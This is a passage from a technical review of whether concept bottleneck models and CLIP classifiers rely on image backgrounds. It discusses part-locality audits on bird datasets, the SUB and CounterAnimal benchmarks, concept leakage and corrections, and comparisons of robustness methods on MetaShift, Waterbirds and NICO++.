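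For the standard CBM, the box contained the right part only 11.7% to 26.2% of the time, depending on which of eight networks the model used. If the input is 224 pixels wide, as is usual for these networks, the box covers 16% of the picture, so the lowest results are no better than random placement. These CBMs still classified species with 77% to 82% accuracy.

Patch-restricted models let Saralajew and colleagues do a similar check without saliency maps. The researchers counted how often the patch that produced a correct concept prediction lay within about 34 pixels of the annotated part.

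| Part that the concept describes | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained with class-level labels, the models mostly used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail. The head is very useful for identifying a species, and the species determines every class-level concept label. Per-image labels reduced this reliance on the head because wing labels can then differ between two birds of the same species. They helped little with tails and legs, which are small and often hidden.

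### Hiding the relevant part

If a score depends on the wing, hiding the wing should change the score more than hiding something else. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the part a concept describes or an unrelated part, and measured the average change in the concept prediction on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model on CUB | Relevant part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
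|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The two columns are almost the same for every model. The small size of the changes is less informative, because the average includes absent concepts, whose scores are already near zero and can barely fall. Huang and colleagues report one case in which removing a bird's whole head lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

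Raman and colleagues found that correlations between concepts partly cause this problem. They prove that a predictor can have a low error on one concept while using only other concepts, if enough of them are strongly correlated with the first. But the problem also appeared in synthetic pictures where the shapes at different positions were independent. Networks with perfect accuracy on these pictures still changed their prediction for one shape when the researchers made adversarial changes elsewhere in the picture, and deeper networks did so more. A concept predictor could therefore be sensitive to the background even without a correlation in the training set, although adversarial changes are much less natural than a new background.

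Saralajew and colleagues blurred parts instead of blacking them out, and tested only concepts that were present. For the CEM, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.017 for a random area and 0.031 for an unrelated part. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a person inspecting the concept scores would have had little chance of seeing why.

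The patch-restricted model's scores fell far more, by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, so blurring did remove usable evidence. But blurring an unrelated part still lowered them by 0.284, about two thirds as much. Hiding the head had the largest effect, lowering the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while hiding other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135. This agrees with the location results.

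#### Models designed to use local evidence

Some concept models are designed to tie each score to the right region. Huang and colleagues base concept predictions on learned prototypes of bird parts and add losses that keep the network's internal grid aligned with the picture. With these changes, the box contained the right part 42% to 71% of the time, and species accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher than for the standard CBM. Better grounding therefore need not reduce accuracy, at least on cropped birds.

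Saralajew and colleagues point out that such losses encourage locality but do not guarantee it, because a position in a deep network's grid can contain information from other parts of the image. They also describe prototype-grounded concept models, a 2026 design that computes concepts on segmented image parts. Segmentation could exclude the background, but on CUB the design uses no segmenter and treats the whole image as one part, so the background is still included.

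### Changing the bird: SUB

Hiding a part can produce pictures unlike anything in training. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a bird a different attribute, such as a yellow crown on a blue jay. Its dataset has 38,400 generated images of 33 CUB species. The 45 concepts mentioned in the abstract were candidates, of which 32 remained after filtering. Of these, 17 are among the 112 concepts that CBMs on CUB normally use.

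An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate the jay alongside a bird for which a yellow crown is easy to draw. Early in the process, they average the two images wherever the images are similar, and later they let them diverge. A vision-language model then checks for the attribute, and the researchers keep the best 50 of 500 images for each pair of species and attribute. After people reviewed a sample, the researchers removed unreliable attributes and pairs, which left 768 pairs.

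The table shows the share of images in which a model detected the new attribute, the share in which it correctly classified the old one as absent, and its accuracy for the same attributes on real CUB photographs.

| Model and training labels | New attribute detected | Old attribute reported absent | Same attributes on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
| Independent CBM, class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
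| Joint CBM, class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Independent CBM, per-image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| Joint CBM, per-image | 27.1% | 67.1% | 83.4% |
| CBM trained separately for each concept | 0.4% | 100% | 78.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin flip would, but a model can fail this test simply by predicting "absent" too often, as the separately trained CBM did. Adding the first two columns corrects for this. A coin flip, or any fixed answer, gives a total of 100. The two standard CBMs with class-level labels got 92 and 88, the CEM 133 and people 191. By this measure, the CEM's scores respond to the visible attribute, though much less reliably than people do, and the standard CBMs' scores show no useful response.

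Bader and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the attribute list of the most similar training species. A model that did only this would miss the new attribute and keep the old one, scoring near 0% in both columns. The standard CBMs dropped the old attribute about half the time, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Generated images may also cause concept prediction errors in other ways. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing species that a separate classifier always recognised in generated images, but results for unedited generated birds would be a better control.

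Vision-language models also made errors. When choosing among all the attributes in a group, the best model, EVA-CLIP, picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for chance and 92.4% for people. These models therefore do detect attributes, but CLIP still chose the old attribute in about 27% of cases. Text-concept models built on them would inherit such errors.

#### Why SUB does not test the background

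SUB changes the bird and therefore the correct concept values, while a background shift leaves both unchanged. A score can therefore fail one test and pass the other. The table shows the expected results for three hypothetical "black wing" scores, each based on a single kind of evidence.

| Evidence behind the score | Wing hidden | Wing recoloured, as in SUB | Bird moved to a new scene |
|---|---|---|---|
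| The wing | Changes | Changes correctly | Stays correct |
| The head | Stays the same | Stays the same, now wrong | Stays correct |
| The scene | Stays the same | Stays the same, now wrong | Often becomes wrong |

A wing score that relies on the head is badly grounded but robust to new backgrounds, because the head moves with the bird. Hiding or recolouring the wing cannot distinguish such a score from one that relies on the scene. The audits therefore neither contradict the lower TravelingBirds errors of concept models nor explain the errors that remain. They show that networks trained on concept labels often learn to recognise species instead of attributes. If the scene also identifies the species, as it does in TravelingBirds, the labels do not favour the head over the scene.

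### Correcting concepts after a shift

A person can correct wrong concept scores, which should help when the background caused the errors. How well this works depends on what the correction replaces. In the original CBM, a correction sets the score to a fixed value, so once someone has corrected every concept, the label predictor gets the same input for a given set of concepts in any scene. With all 112 class-level concepts, this input identifies the species, so the background no longer affects the prediction.

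When a person corrects a concept in a CEM, the correction selects the vector for "present" or "absent", but the network still computes that vector from the image. TravelingBirds shows yellow-headed blackbirds on aircraft carriers in the training images and in saunas in the test images. Even after a person corrects every concept for a test image, the CEM's vectors may still contain information about the sauna. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the resulting harm leakage poisoning.

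The paper that introduces MixCEM proposes a minimum standard for corrections. Once someone has corrected a set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only those concepts and no image. On test images with random black and white pixels, existing models with leakage often fell below this level. MixCEM mostly met it, and did up to about 48% better than the CEM on an animal dataset with few concepts. For background changes, the published comparison is MixCEM's lead of more than 10 points over IntCEM with a quarter of the concepts, described earlier.

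These experiments probably overstate what a real user could achieve, because the "corrections" on CUB are class-level labels. Judging by CUB's annotators, a person who entered only what is visible in the image would disagree with those labels on roughly 20 of the 112 concepts.

Poor grounding also causes a problem when people correct concept scores in sequential and joint models. The label predictors in these models learn from the model's own scores, so if the "curved beak" score tracks the species, they learn to treat it as evidence of the species. A person who corrects the score after looking at the beak then supplies a value with a different meaning from the one the predictor learned. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument but did not test interventions. It should not apply to independent training, where the label predictor learns from the annotated concepts.

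### The case for some leakage

In the paper that supplied the definitions above, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model that uses only an incomplete list cannot be accurate. With only 22 of the CUB concepts, an independent CBM reached 47.6% species accuracy. A hybrid model, which adds 500 unnamed values to the 22 concept scores, reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well.

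Leakage is benign, in this account, if each concept's representation can be split into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that expresses the concept and a remainder $R_i$, and two conditions hold:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

Here $X$ is the image, $R$ is all the remainders, and the subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The left condition requires the remainders to contain all the information about the species that is in the image but not in the concepts. The right condition requires each concept's own contribution to stay in $\bar{C}_i$, where a person can correct it.

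To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that penalizes wrong species predictions when all concept scores are set to their true values. With this loss, the hybrid model improved steadily as its concepts were corrected, whereas leaky models without it sometimes did not improve. Its label predictor also used the concepts much as the independent CBM did. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two independent CBMs with different random seeds and 2.0 for a hybrid without the added loss.

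This is a good reply to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it does not resolve the background problem. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about shortcuts legitimate, but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. The two conditions do not exclude the use of backgrounds, because both refer to the training distribution. Suppose several species have the same values for all 22 concepts. In TravelingBirds, a remainder could use the scene to choose among them and still satisfy both conditions in training. On the shuffled test, corrected concepts would narrow the choice to the right group of species, but the scene would then point to the wrong species within it.

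The full set of class-level concepts already determines the species, so $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is zero and this justification for leakage no longer applies. If the list is incomplete, a developer who expects new backgrounds has to check the unnamed values as well as the concepts, for instance by replacing the scene behind each bird and measuring how much those values change.

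## Tests on natural photographs

Waterbirds and TravelingBirds consist of composite images, so results on them may not carry over to photographs of birds in their natural habitats. Tests on natural photographs confirm that unfamiliar surroundings lower accuracy. It is much less clear how much of the loss comes from the background itself, and few of these tests include concept-based models.

### Camera traps and ImageNet backgrounds

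A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when an animal passes, so all its pictures have nearly the same background. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) uses pictures from twenty such cameras to test whether models trained on a handful of locations can find and name animals at new ones. The models did poorly at the new locations, especially at naming the animals.

*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reports that accuracy sometimes collapses when biologists take a model to a new region, because the background changes and because species appear that the model was not trained on. Even a classifier that didn't use the background would misclassify new species. Lighting and visibility can differ too. *WildIng* (2026) uses the Terra Incognita pictures, from the southwestern United States, alongside pictures from the African savanna, and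 notes that the American ones have poor light at night, motion blur and animals half hidden by vegetation.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2020 with ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. In one version, they put each object on the background of a photograph from a randomly chosen class. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies on this version of 81.1% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 and 91.9% for a larger CLIP model. Replacing everything except the object with plain grey and cropping the image to the object raised accuracy to 85.6% and 95.2%.

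The random backgrounds thus seem to have lowered these models' scores by 3 to 5 points, but this is probably an overestimate, because Rubinstein and colleagues used the true label to decide which object in the picture to keep. When they chose the object without the label, the larger model scored only 88.6%, lower than its score with the random backgrounds left in.

### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, avoided editing altogether. They built a test set called CounterAnimal from ordinary wildlife photographs:

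1. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
2. They removed mislabelled and unclear photographs by hand.
3. They labelled the remaining backgrounds, choosing from 14 types such as snow, grass and water.
4. They measured how well one CLIP model recognised each animal on each background, and kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5%. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

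This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The models have to choose the right label from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For black swans, its accuracy fell from 93.6% on water to 68.9% on earth, and for vultures from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees.

The table shows six of the 21 CLIP models that Wang and colleagues list, from smaller to larger networks. The last column gives the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

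| Network and training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION400M (used for the selection) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/32, LAION2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

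Every model did worse on the hard photographs. The first model's drop is inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds on which that model did worst. The three other ViT-B/32 models in their list dropped by 22 to 24 points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and better-filtered training data make CLIP more robust, while more data alone does not. The drop in accuracy in percentage points supports this, but the ratio of error rates does not. For all 21 models, the error rate on hard photographs was between 1.5 and 2.1 times the rate on easy ones. The best models make fewer mistakes on both kinds of photograph, but an unusual background still roughly doubles their error rate. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so current multimodal models may behave differently.

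Networks trained only on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP models. This is only weak evidence that they rely less on backgrounds in general, because the test photographs were chosen for backgrounds that mislead CLIP. A test set selected with an ImageNet network might well favour CLIP.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

If the background caused the whole drop on CounterAnimal, hiding it should make the two groups equally easy. When Rubinstein and colleagues again put the animals on plain grey, the gap between the groups for a ViT-L/14 CLIP model shrank only from 15.0 to 8.5 points. On Waterbirds, the same treatment raised worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0%. They conclude that the hard photographs are harder for other reasons too. The background may not account for all of the 6.5-point reduction either, because the researchers also enlarged each animal to fill the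 frame, which would help with animals photographed from far away.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) estimate an even smaller role for the background. They group similar patches of an image, stop CLIP from using one group at a time, and measure how much its score for the predicted class falls. They count a wrong answer as a background error if the regions that matter most lie outside the animal.

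A ViT-B/16 CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background errors made up 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that flamingos have different poses in the two groups.

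This method probably underestimates the background's influence because it assigns each mistake to a single cause. For example, an animal's spots might make "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally likely, and dry grass might then lead the model to choose "cheetah". The animal still contributes most to the score, so the mistake does not count as a background error. Judging by these two experiments, the background's share of the CounterAnimal drop could be from a tenth to two fifths.

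Agarwal and colleagues also made a test set, COVAR, in which they control the background. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put every object on 20 kinds of background, including a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. The accuracy of the same CLIP model fell by 23.8 points on average, but it hardly changed for some classes and fell by more than 50 points for others. The average drop is larger than on CounterAnimal, which is plausible because some of the pairings, such as a swan in a kitchen, are rare in photographs. The editing model may also have altered some of the objects.

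#### Comparing pasted and natural images

Pasting birds onto new backgrounds lets researchers set the correlation exactly and keep the bird the same, so they can attribute a changed prediction to the new scene or to flaws in the composite, such as a bird that is too large for its scene. Natural photographs don't have these flaws, but other things change along with the background. For example, a vulture's wings are folded in a tree but spread in the sky. Unusual combinations of animal and background are also rare in the training data, so a model may have had little training on how the animal looks in them.

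Zaazou and Thomas pair similar animals from CounterAnimal, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, and train a classifier on photographs in which each animal appears on only one background. In most of the test photographs, the backgrounds are swapped. The correlation between animal and background in training is 100%, as in TravelingBirds, but every image is a real photograph. Differences in pose and light remain, and a classifier could learn those instead of the background. The same split would be suitable for comparing a concept bottleneck with a black-box model built on the same network.

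### Concept models on MetaShift

To test concept models for this problem on natural photographs, researchers have mainly used MetaShift, which Liang and Zou introduced in 2022. As *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* explains, MetaShift draws on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs whose scene graphs list the objects in each picture and their relationships. Researchers can use these lists to sort photographs of an object by what else is in the picture. They can then train on beds with cats, for example, and test on beds with dogs, without editing any images.

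Enouen and Galhotra used a version in which the model classifies images as cats or dogs and the misleading feature is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. It has 2,738 training images from COCO, another photograph collection. They tested the same two models and the same corrections as on Waterbirds.

| Treatment | Post-hoc CBM, average | Post-hoc CBM, worst group | PIP-Net, average | PIP-Net, worst group |
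|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.9% | 84.5% ± 2.2 | 80.9% | 52.4% ± 2.0 |
| Deletion only | 89.0% | 73.9% ± 15.0 | 81.4% | 55.0% ± 2.6 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 93.1% | 84.4% ± 2.7 | 81.2% | 53.3% ± 2.1 |
| Reweighting only | 93.1% | 87.3% ± 1.8 | 81.8% | 56.1% ± 1.3 |
| CBDebug | 93.4% | 89.3% ± 1.3 | 82.3% | 57.3% ± 3.1 |

Much as on Waterbirds, deletion alone hurt the Post-hoc CBM, and CBDebug improved both models. But the Post-hoc CBM did better than PIP-Net here, whereas on Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy was 25.8%, compared with 71.9% for PIP-Net.

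#### Possible reasons for the reversal

The Post-hoc CBM uses a large CLIP network trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, which must have included many cats and dogs. PIP-Net uses the much smaller ConvNeXt-tiny and had to adapt it with fewer than 3,000 images. These differences probably helped the Post-hoc CBM on MetaShift. But the Post-hoc CBM used the same CLIP network on Waterbirds, where its worst-group accuracy was almost 60 points lower, so the network alone cannot explain that difference. CLIP may be much better at telling cats from dogs than at sorting 200 species into waterbirds and landbirds.

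The concept lists differ too. For MetaShift, Enouen and Galhotra had GPT-4o, a language model, list visual features of cats and dogs, and removed the words "cat" and "dog". The Post-hoc CBM's five strongest concepts for dogs were "floppy ears", "wide muzzle", "short snout", "narrow muzzle" and "long snout". Its five strongest for cats included both "long whiskers" and "short whiskers". A muzzle cannot be both wide and narrow, so these scores probably don't measure its width. More likely, CLIP associates "muzzle" and "snout" with dogs and "whiskers" with cats, and the phrases work as substitutes for the deleted class names. Such concepts could make a model robust to new backgrounds without describing what is in the picture. Bird phrases such as "orange nape" are not as strongly linked to either Waterbirds class.

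The model also used "bookcase" as a concept for cats, which suggests it had learned something about indoor scenes. After the users deleted the concepts they had marked and the researchers retrained the model in the ordinary way, "bedroom" appeared among the top five concepts instead.

A third possibility is that the two datasets test different things. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, measure how much the misleading correlation adds to the difficulty of a task. They train one ResNet-50 in the standard way and another with weights that give small groups more influence. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks assign to the correct labels $Y$ of the worst group's test images $X$:

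$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{reweighted model})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{standard model})}.$$

If $K$ is large, discouraging the network from using the correlation helps a lot. Bell and colleagues found that $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds but only 0.18 for an indoor–outdoor version of MetaShift. A good score on MetaShift may therefore reflect good recognition of cats and dogs more than resistance to a shortcut. PIP-Net's results do not fit this explanation well, because the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy was larger on MetaShift (28.5 points) than on Waterbirds (20.4 points).

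Running the Post-hoc CBM on ConvNeXt-tiny instead of CLIP would directly test whether the backbone is the main cause of PIP-Net's worse result on MetaShift. This is possible because developers can also derive the Post-hoc CBM's concept directions from labelled example images, without CLIP. If PIP-Net still did worse, the backbone would not be the main cause.

### Removing a misleading concept on MetaShift

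The Hoeffding model, which gives each concept a curve instead of a single weight, was tested differently on MetaShift. Its developers used five-class tasks in which only one class changes context, for example from beds with cats in training to beds with dogs in the test. They compared the model with a linear concept model before and after setting the misleading concepts to zero, without retraining.

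| | Linear model, before | Linear model, after | Hoeffding model, before | Hoeffding model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six shifts | 85.0% | 78.1% | 84.8% | 83.1% |
| All classes, beds with cats to beds with dogs | 90.6% | 76.4% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Beds only, same shift | 78% | 0% | 87% | 82% |

The two models were equally accurate at first. Removing the concepts lowered the average accuracy of both, but much more for the linear model, which no longer recognised any beds in the shift from cats to dogs. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models* takes this as evidence that the linear model had relied entirely on the cat shortcut. That is hard to reconcile with the 78% the linear model scored on test beds with dogs before the removal. CLIP may give dogs a fairly high score for "cat", so the concept worked as a general sign of a pet on a bed. Or the removal may have shifted the class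 score by a constant amount, as deletion probably did on Waterbirds.

Most of the Hoeffding model's advantage also comes from beds. In the two shifts involving beds, its accuracy after the removal was 11 and 15 points higher than the linear model's. In the four shifts involving tables, the difference ranged from 4 points lower to 5 points higher. The curves may protect a model when it relies heavily on one concept, but these results do not show that they make it generally more robust. The cat in a photograph of a cat on a bed is also another object rather than scenery. The scores are averages over five classes, so they are not comparable with Enouen and Galhotra's worst-group accuracies.

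### Whether the same methods win on pasted and natural images

A developer who picks the best method on Waterbirds may get one that does poorly on real photographs. Bell and colleagues compared published results on Waterbirds and other benchmarks for 22 training methods, all for ordinary black-box networks. One of these benchmarks, NICO++, has photographs of objects, animals and plants in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, which refits only the last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

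Bell and colleagues also built Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with streets and farmland in place of water and forest. The next table gives worst-group accuracies from their comparison of methods. LISA, which trains on mixtures of images, had the highest on Waterbirds. ReSample and ReWeight are two forms of upweighting.

| Method | Waterbirds (pasted) | Citybirds (pasted) | MetaShift (natural) | NICO++ (natural) |
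|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 87.0% | 88.5% | 72.3% | – |
| ReWeight | 86.7% | 90.5% | – | – |
| ReSample | 85.6% | 88.2% | 80.0% | 35.6% |
| Group DRO | 84.8% | 89.5% | 75.9% | 33.3% |

LISA, which does well on Waterbirds, scores 2 points below the best method, ReWeight, on Citybirds and almost 8 points below ReSample on MetaShift. Rankings therefore seem to transfer better between two sets of pasted birds than from pasted birds to natural photographs, though this comparison covers only a few datasets.

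The disagreement could have a cause other than the pasting. $K$ is −0.47 for NICO++, so reweighting the groups made the worst group's labels less likely. A method designed to break a misleading correlation has little to gain there. Chance may also play a part. The worst-group scores on NICO++ of Group DRO, ReSample and the best method (37.8%) equal 15, 16 and 17 out of 45, which suggests that the worst group is very small and that a few images could change the methods' ranking.

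Natural photographs without background labels are of little use for ranking methods. Bell and colleagues tested methods on the unedited ImageNet-9 photographs, but they had only class labels, so they used the nine classes as groups. Accuracy barely differed between these groups, and the methods all scored about the same. They did not test the version with swapped backgrounds, so this result is not evidence against it.

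Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to that of the developer's own data. This worked better than averaging over all benchmarks for most of the datasets they tried, but not for MetaShift. The benchmark with the closest $K$ to MetaShift was a set of coloured digits, and choosing by its results meant choosing LISA, which scored 72.3% on MetaShift.
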